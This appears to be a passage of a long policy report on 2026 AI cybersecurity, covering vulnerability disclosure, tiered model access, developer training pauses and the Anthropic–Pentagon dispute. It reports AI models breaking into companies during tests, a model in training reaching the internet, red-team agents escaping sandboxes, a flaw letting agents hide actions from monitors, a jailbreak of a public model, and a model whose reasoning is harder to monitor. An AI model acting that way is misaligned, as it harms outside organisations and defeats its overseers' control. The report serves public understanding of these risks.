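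|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November column includes flaws found by other Claude models, so the figures for the two dates are not perfectly comparable. A patch counts once the maintainers release it, whether or not anyone has installed it.

Outside counts are less favorable. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixes marked in the public ledger that accompanies the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure". Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when the disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference between 217 and 629. In his own search, Garrity found 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities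 credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all vulnerabilities published in 2026.

Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers. That may be right, but the number would also be low if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

Outsiders can't settle these arguments because they see little of the data. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that the company "just says 'trust us'". Two months after announcing the project, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 ledger entries, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that wants the public to have access to such data. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but that reason no longer applies once users have had time to install the fix.

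### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Anthropic describes verifying and patching flaws as the bottleneck, because people do most of that work while a model does most of the searching. For each possible flaw, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real. Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers through this process.

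Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports, almost two-thirds of its total, without an independent check, sometimes at their request. Skipping the check gets reports out faster but leaves more of the checking to maintainers, many of them volunteers who already receive many poor AI-written bug reports. A high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

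The quality of the reports seems to vary widely. The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*, a Russian article on Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects, says the company checked 97 serious findings and judged one to be a false alarm. But by VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic checked its own work, and curl is a single project that people have examined closely for decades, so neither result is strong evidence about the quality of the average report.

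Companies that fix their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and suggests patches, customers used it with the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By the end of that period, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws found mostly with the stronger Mythos Preview. Patching speed seems to depend more on having someone with the time and authority to change the code than on having the strongest model.

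Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by moving money and tools towards fixing vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) described a similar shift in June, from discovering vulnerabilities to automating the whole process of patching them. A model can write a patch quickly, but someone who knows the software still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything.

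### How much a head start is worth

Restricting a model delays attackers until they can get similar skills from an open-weight model, which nobody can restrict. AISI estimated this lag by testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag is shrinking.

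A simple formula shows what defenders can do in that time:

flaws left when the lag ends = starting stock − (patches per month × months of lag)

The result cannot fall below zero. Suppose the restricted model and the later open-weight model can both find the same 5,000 flaws, which is close to the number Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers. The maintainers patched 532 between 22 May and 2 November, or about 100 a month, which gives the first row of the table.

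| Patches per month | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,600 | 4,300 |
| 500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

At 100 patches a month, at least 86% of the flaws remain unpatched when attackers catch up. To patch all 5,000 before then, maintainers would need to fix about 714 a month with a seven-month lag or 1,250 with a four-month lag. Three extra months of secrecy help little at the lowest rate, but at 500 patches a month they halve the number of flaws left.

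More flaws could remain open in practice, because users don't install patches immediately. If installation takes a month, a four-month lag allows only three months of useful patching. At 1,000 patches a month, that leaves 2,000 flaws open instead of 1,000. Programmers also add new flaws while maintainers fix old ones.

The situation could also be better, because some flaws are more dangerous than others. If attackers would exploit only 6% of the 5,000 flaws, as they have historically, maintainers could fix those 300 in three months at the current pace. But they would have to know which 300 to fix, and models that make exploits easier to write will probably make more flaws worth attacking. Even so, choosing the right flaws to patch first may help more than any realistic increase in patching speed.

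Defenders can also reduce the starting stock without finding the flaws, by closing off code that strangers don't need to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an Anthropic study that looked for such code in 25 open-source projects. After Anthropic reported its findings to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, a new version put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who had not logged in. If flaws were spread evenly, a cut of that size would reduce the 5,000 to 4,000 at once.

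AISI measured the lag with models weaker than Mythos Preview, and the lag may be longer after a larger jump in ability. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. If AISI's lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, the head start would have ended between August and November 2026, counting from the model's announcement.

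### Who is left out

When a developer limits access to partners it chooses, other defenders have to wait. JPMorganChase was the only major bank among Glasswing's launch partners. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* reports that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup later got access to test the model after US officials pressed for it. Small credit unions don't have officials pressing for them to get access.

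The gap between organisations with strong and weak security predates these programmes. In May 2025 the UK's NCSC predicted that the divide between organisations that can keep up with AI-assisted threats and those that can't would grow over the following two years, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. Restricted access could widen that divide if the best tools go to organisations that already have good security teams.

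Developers reply that a fix reaches many more people than the model does. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation patches a flaw, a village clinic can install the update without applying for access to the model. Developers also offer their models through other companies' products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that puts the company's cyber models into security tools and services that organisations already use. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion scheme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money.

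This reply works for flaws in widely used software, but not for an organisation's own mistakes, such as leaving a default password on an internet-connected machine. A subsidy for a model also doesn't pay for an employee to act on what the model finds.

Other countries also worry that their access to American models depends on American decisions. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that countries that fear losing access may turn to Chinese models. It also argues that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from making systems harder to attack. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview because it was the first model of its kind.

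That concession narrows the disagreement, because Anthropic also calls restriction temporary and wants to make such models generally available once it has adequate safeguards. The Stimson Center's objection is strongest if developers keep adding restrictions after each head start ends. Anthropic's October programme already includes its future models, so restricted access now looks like a permanent part of how it sells them.

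### Leaks, refusals and jailbreaks

Vetting reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but it can't guarantee that every approved organisation is honest and secure. For example, one group got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. If each approved organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

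A leaked login is much less serious than a stolen copy of the weights, because the developer still runs the model and can notice strange requests and close the account. OpenAI's rule about approved networks should also make a stolen password less useful. The damage from a leaked login therefore depends mainly on how quickly the developer notices it.

Safeguards on the less restricted tiers can frustrate the defenders those tiers are meant to serve. Many cyber defenders have faced high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In one OpenAI test of exploiting systems remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them. OpenAI reserves such work for Daybreak Red, so the refusals were probably intended. But some security researchers complain that the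 limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

Determined users can get past the safeguards on the public version. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, which led to a US order suspending both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A safeguard that one skilled team can defeat may still stop thousands of less skilled people, and it slows down attackers who do get past it. It protects much less against a government's hackers, who have the time and expertise to defeat it.

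### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

Restricting Mythos Preview protects less than Anthropic suggests if public models can already find most of the vulnerabilities it found. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. State of AI, an unsigned website, reports that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper public models. That result would be weaker evidence if Aisle already knew where the flaws were, because checking one suspicious function is much easier than searching millions of lines of code.

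Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It says many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and are worse at exploiting what they find. Schneier's claim about finding flaws and Anthropic's claim about exploiting them can therefore both be true. Defenders may have had no head start on ordinary flaws, and restricting the model may matter mainly for the difficult step of turning a flaw into an attack.

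Entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise shows that Anthropic counted many flaws twice and is little evidence of whether outsiders found them. Anthropic has a separate process for flaws that were already known, and marks some of those entries as withdrawn. Garrity offers the rise as another reason to think that others are finding the same flaws, and says he had warned that others would find and fix flaws left unrepaired.

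### The attacks since September 2026

The UK's NCSC has reported a significant increase in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. The attackers used "offensive agent frameworks", penetration-testing software that lets AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), a Brazilian report on the NCSC's warning, attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other models. Some organisations lost services, and in other cases attackers broke into systems.

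UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, mentions Artex and Cairn, two free penetration-testing tools released this year. It links their release to the timing of the attacks, but it is unclear whether the NCSC named them or whether attackers used them in these incidents. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation has also warned about attackers using AI penetration-testing tools.

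None of the vulnerabilities in the British incidents was new. The agents looked for systems that anyone could reach from the internet, tried lists of weak passwords, and abused the connections that programs use to exchange data. This fits the NCSC's figures for the year to August, before the rise. In that period, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC said that weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

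Tiered access could have done little to prevent these attacks. The attackers didn't need a frontier model, and a patch for an obscure flaw in wolfSSL does not fix a weak password. Vetting could make illegal resale harder, but it has no effect on open-weight models. Russian hackers are already adapting and retraining such models for their own intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

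## Have developers kept to their policies under pressure?

A developer loses some sales when it restricts a finished model, but it can lose its lead when it stops work on the next one. Pauses and delays are therefore a harder test of how seriously a developer takes safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all announced pauses or delays between August and November 2026. Most followed an incident or were decided by managers, and written rules played a smaller part.

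| When (2026) | Decision | What came before it | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Partly |
| August | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Break-ins by its models during tests | Probably not |
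| By mid-September | Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Probably not |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Arguably |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Unclear |
| November | Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, by its own account | No |
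| Planned | Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before using a new model in research | No incident | No |

### OpenAI's two pauses

Right after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

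OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Only the second reason involves a written rule, because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at that level. A significant share of the work on Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. After a model in training got a message out to the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI had already classified Astra as Critical, so its framework arguably required it to stop once isolation had failed.

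OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access during training and tested its restricted environments beforehand by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting.

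The company said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and the July attack showed that agents will put in days of effort. The pause did benefit outsiders in one way, because the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software depends on, and its maintainers have since released a fix.

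These interruptions delayed other work. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects to put engineers on security.

### A shelved model and a delayed start

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that it said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The Preparedness Framework does not track loss of control as a separate category, so it is hard to say which written threshold would have blocked the release. OpenAI's managers seem to have acted on a problem that their rules did not clearly cover. The decision may not have set OpenAI back much, since GPT-6.2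 Astra came out in November.

Less is public about Meta. In August, one of its Muse models broke into another company during a test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration. ETV Bharat reported that in mid-September Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Anthropic disclosed its August halt at the end of that month in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after it announced the break-ins by its own models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what models can do, not to accidents in testing, so the halt looks like a reaction to events.

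Anthropic's delay of pretraining is different because the company says no incident prompted it. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "recently decided" its next generation of models would need better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Anthropic therefore delayed the work because it had raised its own standard and did not yet meet it.

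Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, alongside the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including senior team leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of other technical employees to these areas. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a number that Amodei considers typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry. The transfers may be a larger sacrifice than the delay, which ends in January, because the people who moved might not return to making models more capable.

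The 14-day wait would begin when Anthropic finishes training a frontier model. During that time, Anthropic would not use the model in research to improve later ones, which would give staff a chance to spot problems before the model influences its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the trial.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up by doing any of this. A training run due in November might have started late anyway for lack of chips or data, and only Anthropic knows whether it would have.

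### What went wrong in the same months

In this period, developers mostly failed by not noticing problems or not disclosing them. Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor the tests that led to the July attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

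Google was slower to disclose. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking skills, by guessing a password in one case and finding login details in a public code repository in the other two. Google reported this on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Google might have published the incidents anyway, but four months was a long delay because other developers were running similar tests and could have learned from the mistake.

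The restart in October had weaknesses too. OpenAI announced it in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so outsiders largely had to take OpenAI's word that it was safe to resume.

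GPT-6 Astra drew more criticism than any other release. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, written the day after the release began, Marcus (2026) objects that OpenAI released a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. He quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, who said Astra appeared able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning, while earlier models could do this only for basic word problems. If Greenblatt is right, people who read Astra's written reasoning will miss more of its thinking than they did with earlier models.

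Greenblatt's remark was a first impression, and Marcus has long distrusted Altman. But OpenAI concedes the general point that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Two weeks before the release, it had also said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI delayed training to improve its monitoring and then released a less monitorable model, so its priorities were at best mixed.

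### Why it is hard to wait alone

According to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), developers say they may fall behind if they slow down and may lose control of their models if they press ahead. A small table shows why good intentions might not be enough. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models with the same safety problem. Each can wait and fix it, or press on. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, in made-up units that combine profit with the value of avoiding a disaster.

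| | B waits | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A presses on** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A does better by waiting (4 instead of 3), because both end up with safer models and neither loses ground. If B presses on, A does better by pressing on too (2 instead of 0), because waiting would lose it customers while B's model stayed dangerous. Both developers would prefer to wait together, but once both are pressing on, neither gains by stopping alone.

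A's choice then depends on how likely it thinks B is to wait. If that probability is p, waiting is worth 4p on average and pressing on is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above two-thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If A has three rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of waiting, and any one of them can spoil the result by pressing on, the chance that all three wait is only 51%. That is below two-thirds, so A would press on even though it thinks each rival is likely to wait.

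According to InfoCom, OpenAI's essay of 30 November describes its September pause as a choice it had to make to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. Shared standards and outside evaluators would let each developer see what the others are doing.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both contain clauses that let them relax their precautions because of competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause when it appeared in April 2025. A promise to wait as long as others wait can work well when developers can clearly see what the others are doing. But if one developer wrongly believes that another has relaxed its precautions and relaxes its own in response, the other then has a real reason to do the same.

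The effect of a delay also depends on the size of the developer's lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer three months ahead, or about 13 weeks, would still have a seven-week lead after such a delay, so waiting alone would be worth more to it than the 0 in the table. A developer one month ahead would fall behind. Amodei also says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size.

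The table assumes that developers would rather wait together than get ahead alone, which may be too generous to them. If getting ahead alone were worth 5 instead of 3, pressing on would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and knowing more about the rival would not help. It would then take a penalty to change the outcome. A penalty of more than 1 for pressing on would make waiting the better response to a rival that waits, and a penalty of more than 2 would make waiting better in every case. Public statements can't show which situation developers are in, because a developer that intended to press on would also benefit from persuading its rivals to wait.

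### Customers and shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Eleven days later, it announced that it was delaying the training of its latest model because of safety concerns. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the shares rose more than 10% during trading that day, after falling the week before, although shareholders who had just paid for fast growth might have been expected to dislike the delay.

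This is weak evidence that investors will accept restraint. Reuters had reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, which may have moved the price. The delay also affects a model that probably would not have earned anything for months. Withdrawing a model that customers already pay for would be a better test.

OpenAI put off this kind of pressure in September, when it said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). But it still has customers to serve. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because people were using Astra more than the company's computers could handle. Around the same time, Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with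 rival laboratories at a staff meeting.

That shortage makes monitoring more expensive, because monitoring uses computing power that OpenAI could otherwise sell. A pause in training may cost less than it appears to if the same chips can serve customers instead.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei believes that competition can also push developers towards safety. He calls this the "Race to the Top", meaning setting an example that others feel pressure to follow, not building safe AI faster than rivals build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that one company publishes, and published analyses of risk help the public judge the industry.

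Amodei's main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and he thinks people underestimate it for the same reason.

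The best recent evidence for him is OpenAI's response to his proposal for embedded evaluators. After he committed Anthropic to them in September, Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI has influenced Anthropic too, since its account of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests.

But developers may also copy each other's looser rules. OpenAI published its clause about competitors in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its lead. Anthropic may have reached that position independently, but both companies' commitments became weaker. Practices also seem to spread more easily when developers give up little to adopt them. Giving outside assessors a desk and a badge is a much smaller sacrifice than losing six weeks of training, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay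 a few hours later by proposing common standards rather than a delay of its own.

Anthropic has to stay near the front of the field to keep its influence, and Amodei admits that this speeds up the whole field. The Future of Life Institute objects to this part of the strategy when it complains about racing. Each delay also reduces the lead that gives Anthropic its influence.

Amodei argues that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments can endanger the public, according to InfoCom. He doesn't claim that setting an example is enough. He also rejects a complete halt to AI development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so stopping would depend on the company's own judgment.

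Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compares Altman's worry to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, since Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down. Altman could partly answer this with the payoff table, because stopping alone might achieve little. Yet OpenAI did stop alone twice, and still released new models in September and November. According to Free Press Journal, Altman himself said in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that developers need not wait for legislation before acting.

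### Restraint as a choice

The record shows that developers can restrain themselves. Anthropic's delay is the strongest case. Its policy might not have required a delay even if its safeguards had been inadequate, because a lead of a few months may not count as significant. Anthropic delayed anyway, in the month of its stock market listing. Someone who thought these companies acted only for commercial reasons would not have predicted that.

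The delays so far have also been short, and the companies that made them were in strong positions. OpenAI paused in September, less than three weeks after releasing a model, when it could not keep up with demand for that model. Anthropic's six-week delay is the longest with a stated length, though Anthropic could extend it. Fixing a leaky test environment can take weeks, but a harder problem, such as a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, might take years. No developer has yet shown that it would wait that long, or that it would wait at all while clearly behind its competitors.

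Managers chose most of these measures, so they can also reverse them. An outsider who read the policies in June could not have predicted most of what the table at the start of this section lists, and the current policies give little basis for predicting the next pause. This matters to rivals as well as the public, because each developer's willingness to wait depends on what it expects the others to do.

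Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend the delay, and by then its new shareholders will also be waiting for the model. Amodei says in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* that the company will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security.

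## What happens when the state is both customer and regulator?

The US government is a customer of AI developers, so it can press them to loosen their precautions, as other customers and shareholders can. Unlike them, it can also ban a developer's products. It wants the strongest models for intelligence, cyber operations and national defence, while the public expects it to stop those models from doing harm.

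As a customer, the state wants early access to a model that follows instructions, but as a regulator it wants refusals, filters and time for testing. Anthropic faced both demands in 2026. In late February the Defense Department moved to blacklist the company for insisting on limits to what the military could do with Claude. In June the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using two Claude models, reportedly because someone had found a way around the limits on one of them.

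### What Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. The usage policy for the military was looser than the public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine decides whom to kill. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these bans.

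For two years, nobody in the department called the bans a security risk. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the military platform GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that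 Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military can't do without it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation and dated it 2 March, three days after the announcements. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

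### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The government's main argument is about democratic control. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Unlike Amodei, a president who uses force badly can be voted out.

Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a ban. If that is accurate, an officer under missile attack might have had to wait for an executive's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But even a fixed rule can cause trouble if the two sides interpret it differently during a war.

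Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. On lethal autonomous warfare, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that the company knew how its models fail. This is a claim about engineering, much as a manufacturer can tell an air force that an engine will stall above a certain altitude without claiming the right to command the aircraft.

The case against mass surveillance is more political. Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people and be limited mainly by having too few staff to read them, but a model could read them all. Anthropic may well be right, but changing outdated law is normally the job of elected legislators. The best defense of a company acting first is that it is declining to help, which anyone may do, and is not stopping the government from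 finding help elsewhere.

Later tests gave Anthropic's engineering argument some support, though the results were embarrassing for the company. On 8 October Anthropic announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes tests by Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, which asked models to draw boxes around military targets in aerial images. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses to plain requests about computer-generated drone scenes. When shown real satellite photographs of a school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran, it marked the school in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's models never did.

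Nobody connected these models to a weapon, but a system that confuses a school with a barracks shouldn't choose targets. The tests also weaken Anthropic's claim that it can enforce the limit well, because no filter blocked any of the responses. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

Even if the government is right about who should decide, its argument supports little more than changing supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. In the payoff table for two developers, Anthropic had waited and its rival had pressed on. Amodei told his staff that the safety measures in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. To go further and stop contractors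 from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, the department needed to show that the company itself was dangerous.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that it had to fight two cases because the department relied on two statutes. The cases have gone in opposite directions.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
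| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's actions | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |

In the California case, Lin found that Anthropic could not disable or alter Claude during a military operation, as Michael had warned in his memo that it might. Once the department has a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and any replacement goes through security testing first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and the memo based much of that distrust on the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated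 against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair process. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit Congress's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. But she accepted that the department may buy from whomever it likes.

Her ruling left the designation under the other statute in place, so Michael could still say afterwards that Anthropic was a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. In April the Washington judges had declined to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department gets AI during a war.

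The D.C. Circuit's September decision depended on the word "manipulate". The statute covers the risk that any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied that word to the way Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but they held that its motives did not matter. In their view, the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might train Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed.

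This is a more plausible fear than a remote shutdown, because training happens before delivery and testers can miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and their safety policies depend on it. Under the majority's reading, one part of the government could exclude a company for a safeguard that another part wants. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

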